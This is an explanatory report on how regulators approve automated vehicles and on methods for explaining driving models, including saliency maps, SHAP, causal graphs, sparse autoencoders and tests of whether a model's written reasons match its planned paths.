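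A company can reasonably set aside a rule about what the driver can see in the mirrors if its car has no driver. But the company makes that decision itself, and might also set aside a rule that still protects passengers. NHTSA has studied how 81 of the standards could apply to unusual designs, so there is plenty of room for disagreement. Zoox instead runs its robotaxis under a federal exemption that came with conditions.

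The query seems to concern the car's equipment more than its driving. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that there was no federal regulation of automated driving systems as of March 2026. It adds that American standards have to be specific and objective. It is much easier to write such a standard for braking distance than for anticipating what a child will do. Tesla therefore did not need NHTSA to approve any evidence about how passengers behave in a Cybercab or what the car's network has learned. NHTSA can ask for such evidence afterwards, as it has done for FSD, and states can add their own conditions.

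### Approval before sale

The European Union has had rules for driverless vehicles since *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). They cover vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. Companies can register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type a year. The European Commission is lifting that cap first for self-parking, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits to 30 km/h. A separate UN rule, Regulation 157, covers Level 3 lane-keeping.

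The UN also writes the rules for partial automation, which it calls driver control assistance. Under its Regulation 171, published on EUR-Lex, such a system may assist the driver but not replace them, and the driver's responsibility does not change.

The UN's vehicle forum adopted two texts on automated driving systems in June 2026. One, a global technical regulation, is for countries with any kind of approval system, including American self-certification. The other, draft Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise one another's type approvals. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that the new framework would enter into force within about a month, but this was wrong for Regulation 185. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation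 will take effect at the end of January 2027.

The global text does not bind manufacturers by itself either. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country has to run its own process to adopt all or part of it, and can give notice that it won't. Sidley expects that the United States almost certainly will not add it to its own regulations.

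Both UN texts contain few numbers. Sidley notes that the draft global regulation requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" but sets no quantitative performance thresholds. According to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

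Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, automated vehicles need national authorisation as well as type approval. The government published ten draft safety principles for authorisation decisions in June 2026 and expects the full framework to be ready by late 2027, according to a summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

China's standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems will become mandatory on 1 July 2027. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to carry out simulation, field and road tests. IGARR's *China* (2026) adds that the assessment includes a safety case. China's representative told the UN forum that the national rule follows the global draft but is more detailed.

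### A safety case for one hazard

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle-engineering company, describes a report containing analyses, test results and a description of the vehicle and its operation. The report must also include an argument that this evidence, taken together, is enough to support the claim of safety.

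Suppose a carmaker wants approval for a Level 3 motorway feature. One hazard it lists is the car driving into thick fog while the user is watching a film. Its main claim is that the risk of a crash then is acceptably low. Four smaller claims support this, and the evidence given for them here is invented for the example.

| Claim | Evidence | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The software detects fog in time | 2,000 simulated fog banks and 40 real ones, with no misses | Fog on the road may look different from fog in the tests |
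| The user takes over within 10 seconds of a request | 60 volunteers in a simulator, all in time | The volunteers were expecting a request |
| If the user does nothing, the car stops on the hard shoulder | 50 successful runs on a test track | There may be no free shoulder |
| The company will notice if any of this goes wrong in service | Automatic reports of takeovers and emergency stops | A fog bank that the software misses may produce no report |

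The automatic stop backs up the user, but both depend on the first claim, that the software detects the fog. If users fail to respond one time in 20 and the automatic stop fails one time in 50, both fail only once in 1,000 fog banks that the software detects. When the software misses the fog, it neither prompts the user to take over nor begins to stop.

Applying the mileage formula to fog banks instead of miles shows how weak the first claim is. After 40 real fog banks without a miss, we can be 95 percent confident only that the miss rate is below about 7 percent. A miss could therefore be about 70 times as likely as a failure of both backups. The 2,000 simulated fog banks help only if simulated fog affects the network the same way real fog does, and nobody can confirm that by reading the network's weights.

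The second claim assumes that owners will respond as the volunteers did. Even among people just like the volunteers, sixty quick responses are consistent with a failure rate of up to 5 percent. Owners who have used the feature for six months without seeing a request may do worse. A good assessor would ask for a trial with such owners, and for fog recordings that the carmaker's engineers did not choose.

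The method makes this kind of challenge easier because the company has to write down its assumptions, but it also lets the company choose the claims and most of the evidence. Britain's Department for Transport received 80 responses to a call for evidence on its safety principles in 2025. According to the department's summary, *Automated vehicles* (2026), some respondents objected to relying on manufacturers' safety cases without enough independent scrutiny, and compared this unfavourably with how governments regulate medicines.

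### Auditing the company

Regulators also audit a manufacturer's safety management system, the procedures and responsibilities by which it finds and reduces risks. An auditor might pick a near miss from the company's records and ask who received the report, what they decided and which software version contained the fix. Sidley explains that under the UN draft, the system must cover the vehicle's whole life, from development to use on the road, with periodic audits by people inside and outside the company. The European Commission also requires manufacturers to make arrangements with suppliers and other organisations involved in developing or running the system. Manufacturers can depend heavily on suppliers, as Ford did when it needed its supplier's tool to read the driver-monitoring data from its two fatal crashes.

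Auditors can confirm that a procedure exists more easily than that it works. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had banned its test drivers from using phones and had installed cameras to film them, which might have satisfied an auditor with a checklist. The auditor would have learned much more about whether Uber enforced the ban by asking to see the last ten reviews of the recordings.

The UN's drafters are still working on guidance for such audits. GlobalAutoRegs lists one proposal to replace a sentence about "effective communication channels" with one about "the existence of communication channels". The stated aim is to streamline the text, and auditors could still ask whether the channels work. But a company could more easily meet the new wording with an unmonitored email address.

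Some driving skills also need a test on the road. In comments on a draft approval rule, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) argued that an audit alone cannot show that a car will obey another country's traffic rules. The council wants authorities to drive the car there and check that it recognises the border and adapts to the new rules.

### What companies must show about people

The regulations mostly require companies to design for human error, and seldom specify how to measure it. Under the EU's driverless rules, a system must cope with reasonably foreseeable errors and misuse to count as safe. On the application form, companies provide a "human machine interaction concept" that covers passengers and remote staff, and list the conditions in which the car requests help.

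Remote staff may not drive the vehicle under these rules, but they may confirm a manoeuvre the software proposes while the vehicle is standing still. Waymo's car in Austin was standing still when a remote assistant wrongly told it that the school bus had no active signals. A European applicant would have to describe how such requests work, but that entry on the form does not require them to report how often staff answer wrongly.

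The UN's new rules for automated driving systems require clear guidance for users on how the system works and its limits, according to FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, doubts that technical performance alone shows that ordinary drivers will know how to use a system safely. Instructions alone are also unlikely to ensure safe use. The driver in San Antonio seemed to understand BlueCruise well but still relied on it too much.

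Draft Regulation 185 also has a provision on where the user is looking. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists an April 2026 proposal for guidance that would divide the relevant area into the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments. A look at one of these zones might be enough, depending on the feature and the situation. A camera could apply this rule, but the rule shares the limits of BlueCruise's gaze tracking.

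For partial automation, regulators need to know whether drivers keep supervising after months of use. Regulation 171 requires the car to monitor drivers' engagement. Tesla's study of where drivers looked before changing lanes, part of its case for European approval, comes closer to showing how they actually behave. Regulators could ask every applicant for a similar study of ordinary owners on long, uneventful drives.

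Authorities also need evidence about human drivers to use as a benchmark. The UN rules and the British draft compare automated vehicles with a "competent and careful" human driver, someone better than the average driver. Proposed UN guidance would let each manufacturer explain how it applies this standard, without favouring any approach. The manufacturer's choice can determine whether a vehicle passes. Suppose one company's model of a careful driver brakes one second after a child appears, and another's takes 1.5 seconds. At 50 km/h, the second driver travels almost seven metres further before braking. A car that brakes after 1.2 seconds would fail the first benchmark but beat the second.

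The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the British consultation on the draft principles, rejects a numerical target such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions. Trials in Britain will be too small to establish such a figure, and collision records would arrive too late for the first authorisations. Britain will instead look for careful behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and two of its agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. This approach avoids the need for a very large test mileage, but it has the same weakness as any short driving test for a trained network.

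The British principles do not cover handovers. The department says other parts of the framework will deal with the safety of returning control to a human.

### Does any law require an explainable driving model?

These regimes require descriptions of the design and records of what the vehicle did. Such material can help an investigator look for the reason a driving model produced a particular output, but it does not provide that reason, and none of the regimes appears to require the company to explain it in terms people understand.

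The EU form calls for an outline of the software's architecture, "e.g. block diagram", and an explanation of how the company determined the system's logic. For a modular system, the diagram would show an inspector which part of the software handles a child half-hidden by a van. For a pure end-to-end model, an accurate diagram could be little more than one box, with camera images going in and a path coming out. China's rules call for documents on system architecture and operating principles, according to Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*. These also sound like descriptions of the design.

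Under the UN draft, vehicles must store safety-related data, and manufacturers must supply the information needed to interpret it. This information might explain that code 3 means a request to take over, but it would not explain why the network failed to make that request two seconds earlier. Manufacturers must also investigate and report safety-relevant events, but a company could presumably do this by identifying the conditions of a failure and retraining the model, without learning what inside the model caused the failure.

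Britain's Department for Transport left explainability out of its ten principles because it believes the subject is "best dealt with elsewhere". It also left out cyber security, but it names the document that sets out its approach to that subject and names none for explainability. The rules due by late 2027 could still require explainability.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 does not fill the gap. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of a vehicle that needs third-party approval, which would normally include an automated driving model. But Article 2(2) exempts such systems from nearly all of the Act's direct duties, because vehicles have their own approval law. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements on transparency, human oversight and record-keeping into account when it writes new rules under the vehicle laws.

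One of the laws concerned is the basis for the EU's driverless rules, so the Commission could add a duty of explanation there. The recitals of its March 2026 amendment do not mention the AI Act. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them, but only for a separate list of uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, which does not include a car's decision to brake.

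The International Transport Forum wants regulators to go further and guarantee a sufficient level of explainability. It recommends that companies design AI systems in a way that makes it possible to explain how particular inputs led to particular decisions. A company that knows why a failure happened can then make sure the same risk does not return. Governments have been more cautious. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in January 2024 the UN working group responsible for automated vehicles changed the title of its paper on AI from "resolution" to "guidance document" to reflect the text's maturity.

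There is a reasonable case for being cautious about requiring companies to explain their models. Such a requirement is useful only if authorities can tell a correct explanation from one that merely sounds plausible. But without it, authorities approve models on the basis of tests, documents and the company's argument that these are enough.

### Should the law allow Level 3 at all?

Most of these governments have decided to allow conditional automation (Level 3). China's mandatory standard covers it, and *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the country had conditionally approved two Level 3 models before publishing the standard. Regulation 157 has allowed Level 3 lane-keeping for years. Participants at the International Transport Forum's roundtable heard the opposing view, that the law should leave Level 3 out because a distracted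 user may handle a hard situation no better than the software.

Regulation 157 addresses this danger by giving the user time to take over. Except in a severe fault, the car must wait at least ten seconds after requesting a takeover before it starts to stop by itself. That is more than three times the average takeover time in the experiments, but participants responded more slowly when they had more time, and quick responses were not always safe.

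Supporters of Level 3 can reply that it spares people the long hours of watching that partial automation requires, and that the law can hold the company responsible while the system drives.

Banning Level 3 might also lead carmakers to sell more hands-free Level 2 systems. ETSC's automation specialist, Frank Mütze, objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* that with such systems "the human remains 100% legally responsible for every action the vehicle takes". The FIA says drivers can mistake them for self-driving systems. A country that allowed these systems while banning Level 3 would still have the vigilance problem and would lose Level 3's clearer division of responsibility.

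The risk depends largely on what the car does when the user fails to respond. If it can safely reach a hard shoulder or lay-by, a missed takeover is mostly an inconvenience, but if it can only stop in its lane, it may end up stationary on a fast road, like the Honda that the Ford hit in San Antonio. That danger is much smaller in a slow traffic jam, where Mercedes offered Drive Pilot. A ban on all Level 3 systems therefore seems too broad, but there is a good case for refusing those that operate at motorway speed and cannot leave the lane without human help.

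The EU already has a stricter rule for driverless vehicles that also have a driver's seat. They may switch between automated and manual driving only while standing still. This removes urgent takeovers, but also much of the convenience of a car that drives itself on the motorway and hands back control at the exit.

### Who can judge the evidence?

Whoever reviews a safety case must be able to find its weak claims, such as one about driving in fog. The International Transport Forum warns that the necessary skills are concentrated in the private sector, and tells authorities to keep building their own. European law lets authorities use designated testing organisations, called technical services, to assess applications, but an authority still has to know enough to ask the right questions and challenge the answers.

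Under the rules for self-parking cars, the manufacturer specifies the smallest vulnerable road user that its system can detect. Testers place an object of that size in the car's path, for instance behind a curve or at the top of a ramp. If a company specified a standing child one metre tall, its car might pass every run and still fail to detect a crawling toddler. The authority sets the pass and fail criteria, and it would have grounds to demand a smaller dummy because the law requires the car to avoid all collisions with road users in its path. But it would first have to recognise that the company's choice is a problem.

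NHTSA's investigations of FSD suggest that the agency has people who can interpret technical evidence, but that the work is slow. The agency took 17 months to move its inquiry into poor visibility from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis. An approval authority could not spend that long on every update. According to a paper on AI in vehicles summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a retrained model counts as a new version that needs fresh validation and assessment. A company that released a retrained model every six weeks would produce almost nine new versions a year. The authority would have to rely on the company to say which parts of its earlier evidence still held.

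Mutual recognition makes the skills of individual authorities more important. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements in draft Regulation 185 would also apply to authorities that receive an approval from another country. Britain's representative answered that the requirements would apply only to the authority granting the approval. Mutual recognition saves dozens of countries from repeating the same work, but if one authority misses the problem with the fog, cars with that fault can go on sale in the other countries.

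## What explanations can be drawn from a driving model?

Engineers can get several kinds of explanation from a driving model. Depending on the method, the result may be a picture, a ranking or a sentence. An invented scene makes these explanations easier to compare. An automated car is travelling at 36 km/h at dusk when a cyclist in a dark jacket, 20 metres ahead, swings out to pass a parked van. A careful driver would brake at 40 percent at that moment. The car's model brakes at only 10 percent, then brakes hard a second later, after the car has travelled almost another 10 metres.

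An engineer wants to know why the model braked so little at first. Six methods might produce the following, again with invented figures.

| Method | Possible output |
|---|---|
| Saliency map | The camera picture, with a bright patch over the van and a faint one over the cyclist |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | Dusk: −17.5 points of braking. Dark jacket: −12.5 points |
| Counterfactual | With a pale jacket, the car would have braked at 30 percent |
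| Internal concept | "Cyclist leaving the kerb" has a value of 0.2, against 0.9 in similar scenes by day |
| Causal graph | Dusk → weak detection of the cyclist → late braking |
| Written reason | "Slow down slightly because of the parked van" |

### Heat maps over the camera picture

A saliency map marks the parts of the picture that influenced the output. In the simplest version, software calculates how much the braking would change if one pixel became slightly brighter:

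saliency of a pixel = |change in braking ÷ small change in the pixel|

Training algorithms already use slopes like this, called gradients, to adjust a network's weights, so mapping every pixel takes little extra computing. A popular variant, Grad-CAM, works with grids of values deeper inside the network, where each grid responds to some visual pattern. It weights each grid by its average gradient and adds the grids together, which gives a coarser but smoother map.

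The faint patch over the cyclist suggests that those pixels had little effect on the braking. But the map would look the same whether the network had merged the cyclist with the van or had recognised a cyclist and predicted that she would stay near the kerb. Motzkus and Bernhard object to saliency maps because the maps show where the model focuses but not what it has learned to represent.

Better training can make the maps sharper without making the driving worse. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, rewarded a network during training when its internal grids responded to different parts of the picture. In a driving simulator, their model broke fewer rules and completed more of its routes than leading competitors, although it used only one camera.

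Mirzaie and Rosenhahn scored the maps by comparing the bright areas with the real objects in the scene. If the bright area covers 400 pixels, the cyclist covers 500 and the two share 300, then together they cover 600 pixels and the overlap is 300 ÷ 600, or 50 percent. A high overlap means that the map looks right to a person, but it does not show what caused the braking. They also measured how closely the amount of highlighting rose and fell with the car's controls. This is more relevant to the cause, but it is still only a correlation.

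### Rankings and counterfactuals

*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) reports that SHAP was the most common method in a survey of 84 papers on explaining automated driving. SHAP uses Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here SHAP uses them to divide the shortfall in braking among features of the scene.

The engineer first chooses a reference scene, in this case daylight and a pale jacket, in which the model brakes at 40 percent. With dusk alone it brakes at 30 percent, with the dark jacket alone at 35, and with both at 10. Dusk therefore costs 10 points if the engineer adds it first but 25 if she adds it after the jacket. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

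dusk = ½ × [(30 − 40) + (10 − 35)] = −17.5 points

jacket = ½ × [(35 − 40) + (10 − 30)] = −12.5 points

The two values add up to the whole 30-point drop. With more features, the formula averages over every possible order. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so software usually samples them or takes mathematical shortcuts. The values also depend on the reference scene. If the engineer had chosen one at dusk, the formula would have attributed none of the drop to the low light.

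A counterfactual is the smallest change to the scene that would have produced a different output. The engineer sets a target, such as 30 percent braking, and an algorithm searches for

the scene x′ closest to the real scene x, such that braking(x′) ≥ 30 percent

Either a pale jacket or daylight would be enough here, so the result depends on which change is smaller under the engineer's definition of "closest". If the algorithm may alter any pixel, it will often find a faint pattern that no person would notice and that would not occur on a real street. Engineers therefore have to limit the search to realistic scenes. A counterfactual is at least easy to check by running the model on the altered scene.

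### Graphs of cause and effect

A Shapley ranking doesn't show whether dusk affected the braking directly or made the cyclist harder to detect. A causal graph shows such routes with arrows. In a structural causal model, each variable also has an equation that calculates it from the variables pointing to it, so engineers can estimate what would happen if they changed one of them:

effect of dusk = E[braking | do(dusk)] − E[braking | do(daylight)]

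E stands for the average. The "do" means that the engineer imposes dusk on the same scenes and changes nothing else. Comparing dusk recordings with noon recordings could mislead her, because the traffic might also differ.

Engineers can draw the graph themselves or have an algorithm learn it from data. One common algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables. It removes a link if the two variables are statistically unrelated after accounting for other variables, then works out the direction of as many of the remaining links as it can.

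Priyadershi and colleagues, all at NVIDIA, mainly study which methods suit which safety standards, but they also tested three methods on the same 1,996 clips of real driving. They altered the camera images in seven ways, including adding fog, rain and excess brightness, and recorded how a driving model's planned path changed. Because they made these alterations themselves, they knew the true cause of each change in the path.

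Under the strictest statistical setting, the learned graph linked only three of the seven disturbances (brightness, darkness and random noise) to changes in the path. A looser setting added fog. The graph never included motion blur, rain or a blocked sensor, although a plain comparison of clean and disturbed clips showed that all seven disturbances had an effect. A missing arrow in the graph therefore does not prove that a disturbance is harmless.

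SHAP did not do well either. When the path moved but the model's written reason stayed the same, SHAP ranked the true disturbance among its top five features 53 percent of the time. The rankings described a second, simpler model that predicted changes in the path from a list of features and accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation, so they may reveal little about the driving model.

In one clip, the researchers had made the picture too bright as the car slowly approached a stop signal. The planned path shifted by more than twice the threshold for the worst quarter of cases. SHAP ranked the brightness eighth, and the anomaly that the causal model detected was a later symptom. The researchers also used software to try to diagnose the disturbance from its later effects. It was right 30.4 percent of the time, slightly less than the 30.8 percent it would have scored by always guessing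 the most common disturbance.

### How to test an explanation

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually caused the output, not just a plausible cause. Researchers knew the cause in advance for the disturbed clips, but they seldom do, so they need other tests.

Engineers can test an explanation by changing whatever it identifies. If the van influenced the braking, as the heat map indicates, editing the van out of the image should change the braking more than editing out an equally large piece of wall. The edit has to be realistic, because a plain grey box in the road might disturb the network for reasons unrelated to the van. Engineers can also change a value inside the network and recalculate the path.

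In a randomisation check, the engineer replaces the network's weights with random numbers and produces the explanation again. The randomised network has learned nothing about cyclists, so if its heat map still outlines the cyclist, the outline must come from the edges in the picture. Some widely used saliency methods have failed this check. Passing it is only a minimum, because an explanation can depend on the trained weights and still be wrong.

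### The Motzkus and Bernhard study

In their July 2026 study, Motzkus and Bernhard intervened inside the networks of two research models, GTRS and iPad, which score many candidate paths and choose the best. GTRS scores each path separately for qualities such as making progress, staying on the drivable road and avoiding collisions.

Just before the scoring, each candidate path has its own list of numbers, which sums up what the model has registered about the scene. The researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder at this point. This is a small network that translates the list into a set of features, only some of which are active at once, and then rebuilds the list from them:

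x ≈ D × z

Here x is the original list, z contains each feature's strength, and D specifies what each feature adds to the list. The researchers left the driving model unchanged and trained the autoencoder to rebuild the original list as closely as possible. The version they chose for GTRS has 256 features and keeps the 64 strongest for each path.

The rebuilt lists preserved more than 99 percent of the variation in the originals, but when GTRS used them instead, its overall driving score fell from 0.524 to 0.496 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model an engineer inspects this way therefore drives slightly differently from the one she wanted to explain.

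#### Giving the features names

The autoencoder produces numbered features without names. To find out what a feature stood for, Motzkus and Bernhard looked up the recorded scenes in which it was most active. They grouped features that tended to be active together and traced each feature's influence back to the camera image. One group responded to intersections and lane markings, another to following other road users. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour.

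An engineer could search in the same way for a feature that is strong whenever a cyclist leaves the kerb. Its low value in the dusk scene would suggest that the network had barely detected the cyclist's movement. She might not find such a feature, because some features have no clear meaning. Motzkus and Bernhard also warn that the heat maps they used to name features can be misleading, for instance when a feature represents weather or lighting rather than an object.

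A feature can also be active without favouring the path the model chooses. In one scene, a feature for yellow markings at left turns was strong, but it counted against the chosen path, which went straight on. To estimate a feature's influence on a score, the researchers used a gradient again:

influence ≈ (slope of the score) × (feature's value − its average value)

The researchers then tested the most influential features by setting each one to its average and recalculating the scores. Features for a car ahead affected the traffic-light score, probably because a car close in front often means a junction. The researchers found this case of causal confusion by looking inside the network, without having to guess which road test would reveal it.

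The researchers also removed whole inputs. Without the rear camera, iPad's features did not change at all, so a cyclist visible only in that camera could not have affected the planned path.

#### Suppressing three features

Feature 177 in GTRS had a negative influence on several scores, and features 59 and 71 were closely related to it. The researchers set all three to zero in every scene. This changed the scores of the candidate paths, so a different path sometimes scored highest. In the examples they show, the altered model selected more moderate paths that kept to the lane instead of fast, risky ones.

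The scores come from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real driving. Higher is better.

| Measure | Autoencoder only | Three features suppressed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 | +0.096 |
| Staying on the drivable road | 0.746 | 0.875 | +0.130 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 | +0.070 |
| Keeping enough time before a collision | 0.900 | 0.967 | +0.066 |
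| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 | +0.054 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 | +0.0002 |
| Making progress | 0.638 | 0.538 | −0.100 |

The fairest baseline is the original model, which scored 0.524 without an autoencoder. The overall gain over that score was about 0.07, or 13 percent. That is a large improvement for switching off three numbers without retraining, though the car also made about a sixth less progress.

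The three features clearly affect the planned path, but the researchers may not have found what caused particular mistakes. A car that drives more cautiously will tend to hit fewer things and leave the road less often, whatever the reason for its caution. Suppressing three randomly chosen features would have been a useful comparison, but the study doesn't report one. It also doesn't give names to features 177, 59 and 71. An engineer might use the same technique to make the car brake earlier for the cyclist without learning why it had braked late.

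The altered model was tested on a benchmark of recorded scenes, not in a car on the road. Such a test cannot show how a driver behind would react to the more hesitant car, or whether the suppressed features matter in situations missing from the recordings.

### Do engineers need to untangle the network first?

Motzkus and Bernhard used an autoencoder because they assumed that single neurons, the individual units of a network, mix unrelated concepts. Researchers studying other kinds of network challenged that assumption in autumn 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped establish the older view, argued that he and other researchers had misread the classic examples.

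The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Cammarata now thinks the two share a V-shaped contour. He proposes that a neuron starts with one pattern and adds related ones during training. In a preliminary audit of a language model, he estimated that about 90 percent of neurons have one main function, if their positive and negative values are counted separately. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely.

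Other evidence supports this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons describe language models as sparsely as autoencoder features do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, research for Anthropic by Shone and Dunlap (2026), examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron added the name "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. But a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1 percent of the sampled cases.

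According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture", and objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. In the cyclist scene, if one neuron responds to cyclists, motorcyclists and people pushing prams, a researcher might reasonably call "vulnerable road user" a single concept, but an engineer investigating a late reaction to a cyclist would want to separate the three groups.

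All this work concerns language and image models, so it does not show how mixed the neurons in driving models are. Autoencoders for language models usually need many more features than there are numbers in the layer they describe. Motzkus and Bernhard needed far fewer than that in the driving study, which fits the newer view. If driving networks can be read neuron by neuron, engineers could skip the autoencoder and avoid the loss of driving quality it caused. The measured effect of suppressing the three features would be valid in either case.

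Autoencoders also need a randomisation check, because they can extract tidy-looking features even from networks with random weights. The usual summary measures often fail to distinguish these features from ones that a network has learned.

### Do written reasons match the driving?

A vision-language-action model turns camera images into both words and a planned path. It generates the words one at a time, each based on the images and the words so far. Developers train it on driving examples paired with written reasons. The sentence about the parked van is therefore another learned output, produced alongside the path, not a record of how the network calculated the path.

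In some earlier models, the component that produced reasons did not receive the driving decision it was supposed to explain. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) fixed this by feeding the decision into that component. It also introduced a score that gives credit only when the action and the reason are both correct. For the cyclist, "stop" with "obstacle: rider" would count, but "stop" with "road is clear" would not.

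This test is stricter than scoring actions and reasons separately, and the new model did better on explanations than earlier ones. But the correct reasons come from labels in the data set. A component that receives the decision "stop" and detects a cyclist in the picture could select the labelled reason even if the decision had depended on the van.

#### Lost in Fog

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested whether a driving model's written reasons and planned paths change together. They used Alpamayo R1, one of NVIDIA's open driving models, which writes a short reason and plans a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. They ran it on 1,996 clips, first with clean pictures and then with eight disturbances: four strengths of random noise, two of fog, and pictures that were too dark or too bright. This gave 15,968 comparisons with the clean results.

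The reason changed in about a third of the comparisons. The path's average deviation was 21.8 metres when the reason changed and 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. These figures are larger than the typical shift at a single point because the measure is the square root of the summed squared shifts at all 64 points. An even shift of 2.7 metres at every point would give 21.8 metres, and an even shift of about half a metre would give 4.1 metres.

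A change in the planned path did not always make it worse. Under the heaviest noise, the average distance between the planned path and the one actually driven rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres. Some of the changes may have meant driving a little slower, which could be sensible when the picture is poor.

Almost 99 percent of the changes to the stated reasons were substantial, involving a different action or object. In one clip, the original reason was to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, but with noise it changed to continuing to drive because nothing needed attention. The reasons were worded just as confidently for disturbed pictures as for clean ones, so a reader could not have told from the text that the camera was the problem.

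Priyadershi and Frtunikj also treated a changed reason as an alarm for a large shift in the path, which they defined as more than 5 metres on their measure.

| Disturbance | Large shifts with a changed reason | Small shifts with a changed reason (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest noise | 79% | 4% |
| Dense fog | 60% | 10% |
| Heaviest noise | 63% | 27% |
| All eight disturbances | 65% | 10% |

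The alarm missed about a third of the large shifts. It worked best on mild disturbances and worst under the heaviest noise, where the model kept producing fluent sentences that had little to do with the scene. The researchers suspect that the part of the model that writes the text then defaults to common phrases. The alarm also needs a clean picture for comparison, which a car in real fog does not have. They suggest comparing the reasons from one moment to the next instead, but have not yet tested this.

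#### Does the sentence influence the path?

Two outputs that change together may both depend on the same earlier calculation. If dusk hides the cyclist from the network, neither the sentence nor the path will account for her, even if the sentence has no influence on the path. Priyadershi and Frtunikj accept this and call the link correlational. Rerunning the clean pictures with different random settings would also have been a useful check, because it would show how often the reason and the path change together when the scene stays the same.

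One intervention cut the written reason down to a single token, roughly a word. The average path error was 2.33 metres with the single token and 2.06 metres with the full reason, which helped under every condition. Writing out the full reason therefore seems to improve the plan. But the improvement may come from the extra calculation a model does when it writes more, rather than from the content of the reason. Having the model write meaningless text of the same length would distinguish between the two explanations.

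A more direct test is to swap the sentence. In the dusk scene, an engineer could force the model to write "slow down because a cyclist is entering the lane" and leave the pictures unchanged. If the car then planned to brake at 40 percent, the sentence would be influencing the path. If it still planned 10 percent, she could not rely on the sentence to explain the braking.

Reasons can also be true but incomplete. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a growing concern at Anthropic that written reasoning will become a weaker guide to what general language models do, because more of their problem-solving happens without appearing in the text. The reasons in the driving experiment were only about 7 to 30 tokens long, which is enough to mention the cyclist or the van but hardly enough to cover everything that made the car brake a second late.

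## Which explanations would help a regulator?

A regulator wants explanations that help her anticipate failures before she approves a vehicle and find out what went wrong after a crash. The table illustrates four uses of an explanation with the late braking for the cyclist at dusk.

| Use | Question | Output that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hazards before approval | Which conditions make the car brake late, and how? | A list of conditions, each with a chain of causes and a measured effect |
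| Checking a specific claim | Does the car brake as early for a dark jacket as for a pale one? | The change in braking when only the jacket changes |
| Monitoring in service | Is the car failing to register something right now? | A warning in time to act, with known rates of misses and false alarms |
| Investigating a crash | Why did the car brake late this time, and would the proposed fix have prevented it? | Replays of the recording in which investigators change one suspected cause at a time |

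Checking a claim is the easiest of the four, because the regulator already knows what to change. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a simple one-camera planner. They then edited pictures to make pairs that differed in, for example, the state of a traffic light or the presence of a stop sign. Some internal features responded systematically to the edits. This supports a claim that the planner registers stop signs, but a regulator would also want to see the planned path change, since a feature can respond to a sign without affecting the driving.

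Motzkus and Bernhard checked whether their model uses information about the car ahead to avoid collisions. They compared the paths the model preferred with paths that would probably hit that car. The features for a car ahead influenced the collision scores much more strongly on the dangerous paths, as they should if the model works as intended.

A monitor doesn't have to give reasons if its warnings are reliable and early. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained a detector called SAFE to predict robots' failures from the internal values of the vision-language-action models that run them. SAFE's users can trade accuracy against warning time. Written reasons look weaker as a monitor. Priyadershi and colleagues found that, in the quarter of their disturbed driving clips where the planned path shifted most, the written reason changed only 48 percent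 of the time.

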